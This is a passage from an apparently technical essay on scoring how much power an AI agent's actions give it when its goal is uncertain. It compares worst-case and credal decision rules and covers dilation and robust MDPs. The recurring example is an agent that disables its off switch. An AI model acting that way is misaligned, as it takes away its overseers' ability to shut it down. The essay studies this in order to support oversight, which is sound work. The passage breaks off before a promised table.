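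Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, argue that a reasonable person might violate Independence in this way if she knows that her list of things that could happen leaves out details. For example, an investor may be able to name some of the factors that affect her returns but doesn't think she has them all. Even if she can assign probabilities to these factors, they don't give her a single probability distribution over returns. An evaluator who knows a few ways in which training can go wrong and suspects that there are others is in a similar position.

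They replace Independence with two weaker axioms. Preference Convexity requires only that mixing a menu with another that is at least as good never makes it worse. Certainty Independence keeps the original requirement only where the third menu has an expected value that the person is sure of, so that mixing with it can't provide a hedge. They prove that a ranking satisfies these and six other axioms, including Monotonicity, exactly when it comes from a formula of this form:

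value of a menu = min over priors of E[value of the best item on the menu]

This is lower power for a far-sighted agent. The correspondence requires an outcome that is the worst under every goal, which Epstein and colleagues admit is an unwanted extra assumption. The running example has no such outcome, but we could add a fifth outcome that no goal rewards. The correspondence also requires every goal's best outcome to have reward 1, one of the conventions we considered for the scale of rewards.

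The set in this formula can be a single prior exactly when mixing two equally good menus never produces a better one. Otherwise the ranking doesn't fully determine the set, and Epstein and colleagues can show only that there is a smallest one. So two evaluators with different sets of goal priors may agree on the lower power of every option set. They would disagree only about patterns of payoffs that no option set produces.

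### Choosing and measuring

To explain why a person might value hedging, Epstein and colleagues imagine her playing against a malevolent nature that fills in the missing details after she has chosen. Tossing a coin before nature moves doesn't help her, because nature sees the result and adapts to it. But if the coin lands after nature has moved, nature can't make both results bad for her.

When we calculate the lower power of Coin flip, we also fix the worst prior before the coin lands, because the agent already has its goal by then. That goal came from training, whose outcome we don't know, and not from an opponent trying to make our score as low as possible.

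A person who has to choose under such ignorance may still have good reason to plan for the worst, because she will receive the payoff and a hedge keeps it from being too low on average under any prior she takes seriously. The evaluator, who isn't choosing for the agent, wants to know which action leaves the agent in the strongest position. That action is Disable the switch if t is below 0.4 and Keep the switch if t is above 0.4. It is never Coin flip, whose score is easier to know because it is the same under every prior, but is not higher as a result.

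Suppose we know that Ann is 170 cm tall, that Ben and Carl are each between 160 and 190 cm, and that one of the two men is at least 180 cm, but we don't know which. If we rank the three by their lowest possible height, Ann comes first, although she certainly isn't the tallest. All three lower bounds are correct, just as it is correct, and sometimes useful, to say that Keep the switch gives the agent a power of at least 0.4. The error is to treat a ranking of lower bounds as a ranking of the quantities themselves.

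Recent work on worst-case rules in AI theory studies how agents choose actions. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents associated with Vanessa Kosoy, lets each of an agent's hypotheses leave some probabilities unspecified. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each option, and the option's value is its lowest expected reward over that set. They identify a special case in which an efficient algorithm can learn to do nearly as well as the highest of these values.

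They also use the word regret, but they measure it from the highest worst-case value rather than from the value of the best option under the true probabilities. Suppose the four actions in our example were a learner's options, with their power scores as expected rewards. A learner who knew the credal sets and always chose Coin flip would have no regret in this sense, whereas its minimax regret score could be as high as 0.4. The lower standard makes sense for a learner that wants an achievable guarantee, but it wouldn't tell us which option was actually best.

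Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also arrive at a worst-case rule, but they start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent whose predictions may leave some probability unassigned. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting it as ignorance, which turns the predictions into a credal set, and they evaluate each policy by its minimum expected utility over that set. For non-negative rewards that include 0, this gives the usual value function, because the worst case assigns the missing probability to rewards of 0 forever. They add that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, which suggests that even someone choosing an action needs a further reason to use the minimum.

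### Whose caution?

Whether a bound is cautious depends on what we are afraid of. Lower power is cautious for an agent that wants power, because it is the amount of power the agent can count on. It is also cautious for someone who wants others to have power, such as a designer whose system is supposed to leave its users with many options.

An overseer who fears that an agent will gain power needs to know the upper power of its actions. Lower power would mislead the overseer, because it can make an action look less worrying as the overseer knows less about the agent's goal. For example, with a contamination set around the even prior, the lower power of Disable the switch is 0.75(1 − ε), which falls from 0.75 with no contamination to 0.6 at ε = 0.2 and 0.375 at ε = 0.5.

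Upper power rises with ignorance, as it should for this purpose, but it isn't a good guide on its own either. An overseer who minimized upper power would choose Coin flip, at 0.5, over Shut down, at 0.7, even though Coin flip gives the agent up to 0.4 more power than Shut down. Hedging raises the lowest possible score and reduces the highest, so the same action seems to give the agent the most power when judged by lower bounds and the least when judged by upper bounds.

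The overseer should instead use the upper bound of the power difference from a baseline, which is the most power the agent could gain by taking the action instead of the baseline. For t between 0.1 and 0.7, with Shut down as the baseline, this bound is 0.8 for Disable the switch, 0.4 for Coin flip and 0.3 for Keep the switch. Keep the switch ranks below Coin flip on this score, although its upper power is 0.3 higher than Coin flip's. It reaches its upper power of 0.8 only at t = 0.7, where shutting down would already give the agent 0.7.

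This bound also gives a sensible score to a coin toss between an action and the baseline. The toss halves the action's power difference under every prior, so it halves the upper bound too. For example, Coin flip tosses between Disable the switch and the baseline, Shut down, and its upper bound is 0.4, half of the 0.8 for Disable the switch. A toss between two other actions can still have an upper bound below the average of theirs, because it hedges between them. If Keep the switch is the baseline, the upper bounds for Disable the switch and Shut down are 0.5 and −0.1, which average to 0.2, but the upper bound for Coin flip is 0.1.

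With the contamination set, Disable the switch can gain at most 0.5 + 0.5ε over Shut down, so the overseer's concern grows with his doubt about the central prior. If he doubts it completely, the set contains every prior, including one on which the agent is certain to want a. Disable the switch and Keep the switch can then each gain as much as 1 over Shut down, so an overseer who looked only at this bound would be just as worried about an agent that left its switch alone.

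## Finding the actions that seek the most power among several

An agent usually has more than two actions, and an evaluator may want to know which one gives it the most power. When the priors disagree, there may be no single answer, so Peter Walley's maximality and Isaac Levi's E-admissibility give a shortlist of actions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) names these two and Gamma-maximin as the main candidate rules for acting on a credal set.

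### Two shortlists

*Maximality* keeps an action unless some other available action scores higher under every prior. *E-admissibility* (the E stands for expectation) keeps an action if, under at least one prior, no other available action scores higher.

In the running example, t again ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, with the rest of the probability split evenly among a, b and c.

| Action | t = 0.1 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.7 | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
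|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | keeps | drops | drops |
| Disable the switch | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Keep the switch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | keeps | keeps | drops |

Interval dominance keeps all four actions, because the greatest lower power is 0.5 and no action has an upper power below that. Maximality drops Shut down, which scores lower than Keep the switch under every prior. E-admissibility also drops Coin flip, since Disable the switch scores highest for t up to 0.4 and Keep the switch from 0.4 on.

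Coin flip scores higher than Disable the switch only when t is above 0.5, and higher than Keep the switch only when t is below 0.25. As Denœux (2019) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, maximality lets us defend an action with a different prior against each rival. Coin flip therefore stays under maximality. E-admissibility requires one prior that works against all the rivals, and it rules out Coin flip because no value of t is both above 0.5 and below 0.25.

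An action is E-admissible if it could be the most powerful, and maximal if no particular other action is certainly more powerful. Coin flip is maximal but not E-admissible. Under every prior, some other action is more powerful, but which one depends on the prior. Ann was in the same position in the height example, since neither man was certainly taller than her.

### Why Coin flip should go

Suppose the agent can choose at random. If it disables the switch with probability 0.4 and keeps it with probability 0.6, it scores 0.6 for every t, as we saw with hedging. This random choice beats Coin flip by 0.1 under every prior in the set, so once we add it to the menu, maximality drops Coin flip too.

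A fair toss between Disable the switch and Keep the switch also beats Coin flip, whatever the range of t. Coin flip is a fair toss between Disable the switch and Shut down. Replacing Shut down with Keep the switch never leaves the agent worse off, whatever its goal, and it helps an agent that wants a.

Such a mixture exists whenever an action fails E-admissibility, provided the set of priors is convex and includes its boundary. Suppose one player picks a prior to make Coin flip look good, and a second player picks an action to beat it. If the second player sees the prior first, she can win by at least 0.1, because the highest available score is never below 0.6. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that she can do equally well without seeing the prior if she can choose at random. Her strategy is the mixture with weights 0.4 and 0.6.

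Conversely, no mixture can beat an E-admissible action under every prior. Under at least one prior, an E-admissible action scores at least as high as every other action, and so at least as high as any average of their scores. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore coincide when all mixtures are available. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, credit this result to Walley and extend it to some open sets of priors. They also show that when a mixture beats an action under every prior, a mixture of only E-admissible actions does too.

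Adding mixtures never changes which of the original actions are E-admissible, because under any given prior a mixture can't score higher than the best action in it. An evaluator who uses E-admissibility therefore doesn't need to find out whether the agent can randomise, but one who uses maximality does, because the verdict on Coin flip depends on it.

Maximality can also keep a mixture of two actions that it rejects. Suppose the agent has unreliable versions of Shut down and Disable the switch. Each fails one time in ten and wrecks the agent, which no goal rewards. The reliable versions beat them under every prior. But a fair toss between the unreliable versions scores 0.45 for every t, which is more than Disable the switch scores at t = 0.7 and more than Shut down or Keep the switch scores at t = 0.1. If Coin flip and other mixtures are not available, maximality keeps this toss. Schervish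 and colleagues point out that E-admissibility can't do this, because a mixture of two rejected actions scores below some other action under every prior.

Someone choosing for herself might still prefer maximality. If she can't randomise and we tell her to reject Coin flip, she can fairly ask what to choose instead, and we can't name an action that is better under every prior. This objection matters less for measurement, because an evaluator can truthfully report that Coin flip isn't the most powerful action without knowing which action is.

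### Six bets on a coin

The same pattern appears in Troffaes's coin example, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The full example has six bets.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 0.28 | Expected value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
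| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 |

Bet 2 has the highest expected value when the probability of heads is below 2/5, bet 3 when it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and bet 1 when it is above 2/3, so these three bets are E-admissible. Maximality also keeps bet 5, which beats bet 2 at one end of the range and bets 1 and 3 at the other. It drops bets 4 and 6, which are worse throughout the range than bets 5 and 1 respectively. Interval dominance keeps bet 6 as well, because its upper value of 2.78 is above the greatest lower value, 2.35.

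| Rule | Bets selected | Actions selected in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximax | 2 | Disable |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | Disable, Keep |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Disable, Keep, Coin flip |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | all four |
| Gamma-maximin | 5 | Coin flip |

Bet 5 corresponds to Coin flip. Troffaes notes that it is worse than taking bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5. This mixture pays 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands, which is 0.05 more than bet 5.

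In the first four rows, each selection contains the one above it, and Troffaes proves that this always holds. We have already seen that an option with the greatest upper value is best under some prior, and that an option that interval-dominates another beats it under every prior. An option that is best under some prior is also maximal, because no rival beats it under every prior. Gamma-maximin always selects maximal options, but they need not be E-admissible, as bet 5 shows.

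Troffaes also points out that ruling out priors can only shorten the lists given by E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance. For example, the first two rules leave only Disable the switch if we learn that t is at most 0.35, and only Keep the switch if we learn that t is at least 0.45.

### What pairwise comparisons miss

We can find the maximal actions by comparing two actions at a time. This doesn't work for E-admissibility. Coin flip is E-admissible against Disable the switch alone and against Keep the switch alone, but not when all three actions are available.

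For the same reason, replacing a list of priors with its convex hull can change which actions are E-admissible. Suppose the list contains only the priors with t = 0.1 and t = 0.7, and we add a fifth action, Gamble, which leaves all four outcomes open with probability 0.65 and otherwise wrecks the agent. Gamble scores 0.65 under every prior. It isn't E-admissible for the list, because Disable the switch scores 0.9 at t = 0.1 and Keep the switch scores 0.8 at t = 0.7. But it is E-admissible for the hull, which contains every t in between, because Gamble scores highest for t between 0.35 and 0.475.

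Comparing two actions at a time cannot detect this change, because a list and its hull give the same minimum and maximum for any power difference. Maximality therefore keeps Gamble in both cases. By contrast, *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, reports that for any two different sets of probabilities, E-admissibility gives different selections from at least one menu.

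Which version of the set to use depends on what the list represents. If the agent came from one of two training processes and each prior correctly describes one of them, Gamble isn't the most powerful action under either prior, and we should keep the list as it is. If the two priors are the ends of a range of reasonable opinion, the values in between belong in the set. Levi's definition required a convex set, but *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement.

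Even with a convex set and all mixtures available, pairwise comparisons can fail if the set leaves out part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states, where one option pays 0.2 in every state, another pays 1 in the first state and 0 elsewhere, and a third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. The third option isn't E-admissible, because it ties for best only under some boundary priors that the set excludes. But no mixture of the other two beats it under every prior in the set. Adding one missing prior, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, makes it E-admissible without changing the result of any pairwise comparison. Evaluators will rarely meet this problem, because limits such as "t is at least 0.1 and at most 0.7" include the boundary.

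### What the label leaves out

We might label the E-admissible actions "possibly the most powerful". This is accurate, but an action gets the label even if it scores highest under only one prior in the set. If t ranged from 0.1 to 0.45, both Disable the switch and Keep the switch would get it. Yet Disable the switch would score higher for t below 0.4, by up to 0.5, while Keep the switch would score higher only for t above 0.4, by at most 0.083.

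An action is also E-admissible if it only ties for the highest score under one prior in the set. Suppose we no longer assume that a, b and c are equally likely, so the set includes a prior that gives "off" probability 1/2, b and c 1/4 each, and a 0. All four actions score 1/2 under this prior, so all four are E-admissible. We can remove Shut down by first discarding any action that another action matches or beats for every goal and beats for at least one, as Troffaes does. But Coin flip remains, because only a mixture improves on it in this way. If the set also includes a prior that gives probability 1 to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes, every action on any menu is E-admissible.

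For these reasons, it helps to report the priors under which an action gets its label. In the running example, readers learn much more from "Disable the switch for t up to 0.4, Keep the switch for t from 0.4" than from the names of the two actions alone.

Like minimax regret, the label depends on which actions are available. If the agent can only shut down or disable the switch, Shut down is possibly the most powerful action, because it scores higher when t is above 0.5. Once the agent can also keep the switch, Shut down loses the label under both rules. Adding actions can remove the label from an action but can't restore it. Operators could therefore remove the label from an action that worries them by offering the agent something more powerful, but this would do little to make anyone safer.

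An action without the label may still be very powerful. Suppose the agent has a second way to disable the switch, but this one has a 1% chance of wrecking the agent. This action scores 0.99(1 − t), always slightly worse than Disable the switch, so both rules drop it. An overseer who watched only the labelled actions would miss it, but one who measured each action's power difference from a baseline would find it.

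When several actions remain, neither rule picks one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that such rules need an extra convention to produce a single number. Levi's theory has a second stage for choosing among the E-admissible options, which can compare their security. If we used lower power at this stage, we would select Keep the switch (0.4) over Disable the switch (0.3). Coin flip has a higher lower power than either, but it would already have been excluded because it is not E-admissible.

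### Finding the actions on each list

Finding the maximal actions among twenty takes at most 190 linear programmes, as we saw. E-admissibility takes one programme per action, so twenty in all. To test action i, we look for a prior p in the set such that

sum over all goals of p(g) × (uᵢ(g) − uⱼ(g)) ≥ 0 for every other action j

where uᵢ(g) is the payoff of action i for goal g. If such a prior exists, action i scores at least as high as every rival under it, and the programme gives us that prior to report.

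If no such prior exists, we can look for the one that comes closest. Denœux gives a programme that minimises the sum of an action's shortfalls against its rivals, which is zero exactly when the action is E-admissible. Minimising the largest shortfall instead has the advantage that the dual programme finds a mixture that beats the action by that amount under every prior. For Coin flip, the largest shortfall reaches its minimum of 0.1 at t = 0.4, and the dual gives the weights 0.4 and 0.6 that we used earlier.

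We can't replace these programmes with a table of scores at the corners of the set, although we can for maximality. Gamble scores highest only between t = 0.35 and t = 0.475, so a table for t = 0.1 and t = 0.7 would not show that it ever does.

Denœux considers E-admissibility much more demanding to compute than maximality, although we counted 20 programmes for E-admissibility and 190 for maximality. His comparison differs because he works with sets of probabilities for which the smallest difference between two options is a simple sum, so checking maximality requires no programmes. The same is true of contamination sets, for which we already have a formula. For these sets, we can find the maximal actions by arithmetic and then test only those for E-admissibility, as he recommends.

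To find one E-admissible action, we pick any prior in the set and take the action with the highest score under that prior. This action must also be maximal, and Nakharutai and colleagues start from it in their algorithm for finding all the maximal actions. Their algorithm was an order of magnitude faster than a method that tests each action with one large programme containing a separate copy of the prior for every rival. Listing all the E-admissible mixtures can take far more computation. Troffaes reports that the known method may need k! programmes for k actions, though far fewer if only some of the actions are E-admissible.

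If the set isn't convex, we can divide it into convex pieces and run the test on each. Decadt and colleagues show how such sets arise when we ask people which options they would reject. Suppose an expert compares Gamble, Disable the switch and Keep the switch, and is sure that Gamble isn't the most powerful but won't say which of the other two beats it. Then t must be below 0.35 or above 0.475, which leaves two separate pieces. An action is E-admissible if it passes the test on either piece. The number of pieces can double with each judgement of this kind, so ten judgements could leave 1,024 pieces to check for every action.

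## Judging sequences of actions and new evidence about goals

So far we have judged one choice at a time, with a fixed set of priors over goals. But the agent keeps acting and evaluators keep learning about its goal, so judgments made at different times have to be consistent.

### Updating prior by prior

The standard way to learn from evidence with a set of probabilities is to update each member by Bayes' rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, members that gave the evidence probability 0 drop out, and the updated members form the new set.

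In the running example, the probability t of "off" ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Suppose a test gives a result that is L times as likely if the agent's goal is not "off" as if it is. Updating divides the odds on "off" by L:

new t = t/(t + L(1 − t))

Disable the switch scores higher than Shut down when t is below 1/2, or odds below 1. The highest prior, t = 0.7, has odds of 7/3, so Disable the switch scores higher under every prior once L exceeds 7/3. With L = 3, t ranges from about 0.04 to 0.44, and Disable the switch leads by at least 0.125. Its comparison with Keep the switch is still prior-dependent, because it scores higher under every prior only if t is always below 0.4, which requires L above 3.5. Several weak results can have the same effect as one strong result. If they are independent given the goal, their ratios multiply, so nine results with L = 1.1 are enough for Disable the switch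 to score higher than Shut down under every prior.

Evidence also changes how much contamination is possible before a verdict fails. Around the even prior, and before any evidence, Disable the switch keeps its lead over Shut down for any ε below 1/3. The worst contaminant puts all its probability on "off", so the largest t in the set is 1/4 + 3ε/4, and the verdict holds while the odds at that t are below L. The limit on ε is therefore (3L − 1)/(3L + 3), which is 2/3 for L = 3.

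The evaluator may not know L exactly. If L could be anything from 2 to 5, t ranges from about 0.02 to 0.54, and the verdict stays prior-dependent. If L could be as low as 1/2, we don't know whether the evidence raises or lowers t. The range is then about 0.02 to 0.82, which is wider than it was before the evidence.

Updating doesn't help an evaluator who starts from the set of all priors. The encyclopedia mentions a modified rule that also removes priors under which the evidence was extremely improbable. Suppose again that we observe something nine times as likely if the agent wants "off". We could remove every prior that gave this evidence less than a fifth of the highest probability any prior gave it. That removes the priors with t below 0.1, and after updating, t runs from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. But the rule uses the evidence twice, once to select priors and once to update them, and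 the result depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of one half would give a range from 0.875 to 1.

### The agent's own choices as evidence

Suppose an agent can keep or disable its switch, and it chooses to keep it. If the agent acts optimally, it doesn't want b or c, because it can't reach either after keeping the switch. It may want "off", or it may want a and be indifferent between the two actions. If agents that want a choose each action half the time, the range of t rises from 0.1–0.7 to about 0.4–0.93.

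We can use this update to judge the agent's next action, but not the action we have just observed. If a far-sighted agent acts optimally, its action does at least as well as any other for every goal compatible with that choice. After we update on the choice, the chosen action therefore scores at least as high as every alternative under every prior. Even an agent that shut itself down would count as seeking at least as much power as if it had disabled its off switch. To avoid this, we should score each action with the priors we held just before the agent took it.

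### Dilation

Sometimes evidence widens an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives a simple example from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After we see the first toss, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

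The same thing can happen to power scores. Suppose the agent wants either "off" or a, each with probability exactly 1/2. A probe gives a reading of "off" or "a", which is correct with probability q whichever goal the agent has. For example, the probe might be a question to the agent, which may answer honestly or lie. We know nothing about q, so the set contains one prior for each q from 0 to 1.

Each reading has probability 1/2 whatever q is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent wants "off" is q after a reading of "off" and 1 − q after a reading of "a". The power of Shut down was exactly 0.5 before the reading, but after either reading it can be anything from 0 to 1. By comparison, an action called Long shot, which leaves both outcomes open with probability 0.4 and otherwise wrecks the agent, scores 0.4 under every prior.

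| | Before the reading | After "off" | After "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of Shut down | 0.5 | q, from 0 to 1 | 1 − q, from 0 to 1 |
| Power of Long shot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Higher lower power | Shut down | Long shot | Long shot |
| Unanimity | Shut down | prior-dependent | prior-dependent |

The ranking by lower power reverses after either reading, so an evaluator who uses it knows in advance that she will change her mind. Under the unanimity rule, the ranking is lost but not reversed, because the power difference now ranges from −0.4 to 0.6.

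A unanimous ranking can't reverse after every possible reading. Under any one prior, the power difference before the reading is the average of the differences after each reading, weighted by that reading's probability under the prior. So if every prior favoured Long shot after every possible reading, every prior would already favour it before the reading.

### Is dilation a defect?

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with sets of probabilities. According to the principle of Reflection, our beliefs now should match the beliefs we expect to have later. We know that after the reading, our interval for "off" will run from 0 to 1, so it seems we should adopt that interval now.

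The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each member of the set satisfies the principle. For example, the prior with q = 0.9 gives "off" a probability of 0.9 after one reading and 0.1 after the other, and these average to 0.5. The two readings also lead to different sets, even though both sets have the same interval for "off". Our beliefs were also less precise at the start than the figure of 0.5 suggests, because the probability that the agent wants "off" and the probe reads "off" is q/2, which could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

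I find this reply convincing, and it suggests that the result is better stated as conditions on q, which the interval from 0 to 1 doesn't show. After a reading of "off", Shut down has more power than Long shot if q is above 0.4. After a reading of "a", Shut down has more power if q is below 0.6.

The encyclopedia also reports an explanation by Hart and Titelbaum. When the probe reads "off", we learn only that the agent wants "off" if and only if the probe is correct. Learning a statement like this gives surprising results even with a single prior, so sets of priors may not be the cause.

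Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore whether we could avoid dilation by changing the updating rule or restricting which sets are reasonable. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) treats dilation as one reason to look for rules that can narrow intervals instead. But a rule that narrowed an interval whatever we learned would also be odd, because if every possible reading would let us exclude the same values, it is hard to see why we needed the reading. This effect, the opposite of dilation, is called contraction, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes it as if "some knowledge is created out of thin air".

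More readings from the same probe don't narrow the interval either. A hundred readings of "off" in a row could come from a probe that is always right or one that is always wrong, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. Differences between priors therefore need not "wash out" in the long run. Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* notes that Bayesians often appeal to results on which they do, given a few constraints.

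It helps to test the probe on agents whose goals we already know. No prior can then be certain of the value of q, because the tests would not change that value. Suppose each prior gives q a beta distribution whose parameters add up to 2, so that it counts for as much as two earlier trials, and its initial expected value may be anything between 0 and 1. If the probe is right about 18 of 20 agents, the expected value of q lies between 18/22 and 20/22, or about 0.82 and 0.91. These are also the new bounds on the power of Shut down after a reading of "off", while the bounds after a reading of "a" are about 0.09 and 0.18. Under every prior, Shut down now ranks above Long shot after "off" and below it after "a". This fits Walley's remark, quoted in the encyclopedia, that priors close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

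### Seidenfeld's argument against planning for the worst

Dilation causes a problem for worst-case decision rules. With a single prior, free information is worth having before a final decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, credit this result to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good and point out that dilation conflicts with it.

Suppose a woman can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the agent wants "off" and a sure payment of 0.4. She uses the worst-case rule Gamma-maximin. Before the reading, she prefers the bet, which is worth 0.5. She knows that after either reading the bet's worst case will be 0, so she will then take the 0.4. If she can't commit to the bet in advance, she should be willing to pay up to 0.1 not to see the reading, even though the reading is free and she may ignore it.

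Troffaes reports that in a 2004 paper comparing Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility, Teddy Seidenfeld argued against using Gamma-maximin for sequential decisions. Grünwald and Halpern cite the same paper on time inconsistency, which occurs when the plan with the best worst case before an observation differs from the choice with the best worst case after it. E-admissibility lets the woman keep to the bet after either reading, because the bet has the higher expected value for some values of q.

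Grünwald and Halpern answer that there is no inconsistency once we specify which game she is playing. They imagine a bookie who picks a prior from the set to hurt her. If he must pick before the reading, she should take the bet and keep it whatever the reading. If he may pick after seeing the reading, she should take the 0.4, and this was also the right choice beforehand. The reading can hurt her in this second game because the bookie learns from it too.

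Their answer supports worst-case planning, but it also lets us identify which game fits the probe. The probe's reliability doesn't depend on what it reads, so q is fixed before the reading, and the woman should keep to her plan. An evaluator who recalculates lower power after the reading is playing the other game, where her worst case for Shut down is q = 0 after a reading of "off" and q = 1 after a reading of "a".

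### Restoring consistency by adding priors

We could make the two games agree by enlarging the set until it is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior we can build by taking the probabilities of the readings from one member and the updated beliefs after each reading from any member, possibly a different one for each reading. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a set is rectangular, choosing by the worst case after each reading also gives a plan with the best worst case beforehand. They also report a closely related 2003 theorem by Epstein and Schneider and its converse, that someone with suitably consistent preferences acts as if she had a rectangular set and planned for the worst.

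The set of priors for the probe isn't rectangular. We can take the updated beliefs after "off" from the prior with q = 0 and those after "a" from the prior with q = 1. Both are certain that the agent wants a, so the combined prior is too. But every original prior assigned probability 1/2 to a, so the combined prior isn't in the set. If we add all such combinations, the lower power of Shut down is 0 from the start. Its ranking against Long shot then no longer reverses, but only because the larger set drops the one thing we knew about the goal, that a has probability 1/2.

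### A goal that stays the same

The same issue arises when we calculate lower power step by step. The model for such a calculation is a robust Markov decision process, where the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set and plans for the worst case. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) explains that solving these processes is NP-hard for general sets, so researchers often assume rectangularity, which here means that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. A backward recursion can then take the worst case at each step.

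For power scores, where the uncertainty is about the goal, such a recursion gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent must alternate between states a and b forever, and its goal is one of the two, with unknown probabilities. It spends half its time in the state it wants, so in the far-sighted limit its power is exactly 1/2 under every prior. The recursion gives a lower power of 0 and an upper power of 1, which are both impossible for an agent whose goal stays fixed. It gets the 0 by treating the agent as always wanting the state it is not in, and the 1 by treating it as always wanting the state it is in.

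Work on robust decision processes distinguishes a static model, where nature must choose the same probabilities every time the agent returns to a state and action, from a dynamic one, where it may choose again. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (2024) reports Iyengar's theorem that if the set is rectangular, a planner who uses stationary policies gets the same worst-case value in both models. This theorem doesn't justify letting goals change, because a goal that rewards a and not b links the rewards of two states, and a rectangular set can't contain such links. If we made the set of goals rectangular, it would also include a goal that rewards neither state, and the agent's lower power would be 0 even if its goal never changed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (2026) reports more generally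 that adversaries who vary their choices over time correspond to rectangular sets.

The recursion is right if the rewards of different states can vary separately, as when we know only a lower and an upper limit for each state's reward. The optimal value never falls when a reward rises, so the worst goal is the single fixed goal with every reward at its lower limit. The recursion could also suit an agent whose goal may change between steps because its developers keep retraining it.

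In other cases the recursion errs in a known direction. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's remark that the dynamic value is a lower bound on the static one. A recursive interval therefore contains the true interval, and if two recursive intervals don't overlap, the true ones don't either. But the recursive interval may be too wide to be useful, as it was for the alternating agent. We avoid the error if we plan for each goal separately, as before.

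### Planning backwards with several priors

An evaluator may also want to compare whole plans, for instance to find the sequence of actions that gives an agent the most power. Ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 plans. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all by discarding inferior actions at the last choice, then working back one step at a time. Troffaes notes, citing his work with de Cooman, that this method can't be used with interval dominance, and that its exponential speedup is a reason to prefer maximality or E-admissibility for sequential problems.

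Dynamic programming can discard a plan that interval dominance would keep. Suppose the last choice is between Coin flip, which scores 0.5 for every t, and the biased coin toss between disabling and keeping the switch, which scores 0.6 for every t. The biased toss interval-dominates Coin flip, so dynamic programming discards Coin flip. Now suppose the agent reaches this choice only if an earlier fair coin lands heads, and shuts down if it lands tails. The plan with the biased toss scores 0.3 + t/2, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, and the plan with Coin flip scores 0.25 + t/2, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance keeps both plans.

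Unanimity doesn't have this problem. The earlier coin toss halves the difference between the plans under every prior but doesn't change its sign, so the plan with the biased toss still leads by 0.05. We can safely discard any later action that another action beats under every updated prior.

A plan may still fail to be E-admissible even if each of its choices is E-admissible. In the probe example, Long shot is E-admissible after a reading of "off" because it scores higher than Shut down if q is below 0.4, and after a reading of "a" because it scores higher if q is above 0.6. But no q satisfies both conditions. Under every prior, the plan to take Long shot after either reading scores 0.4, while the plan to shut down after either reading scores 0.5. Dynamic programming therefore gives us a shortlist of plans, which we must still compare as wholes.

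### Adding up the steps

A puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has the same structure. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin you know nothing about. With one, you lose 10 on heads and win 15 on tails. With the other, you win 15 on heads and lose 10 on tails. The expected value of each bet could be anything from −10 to 15, so it seems permissible to refuse each one. But if you accept both, you are certain to win 5.

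Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, replied that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele argue that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. An evaluator measuring power isn't betting, so she doesn't have to settle this dispute, but she can make a similar mistake if she judges each action separately.

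Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of reaching whichever outcome it wants, and two upgrades become available, one after the other. The first lowers the chance of reaching "off" by 0.3 and raises the chance of reaching each of a, b and c by 0.4. The second raises the chance for "off" by 0.4 and lowers the others by 0.3. With t between 0.1 and 0.7, the changes in power are:

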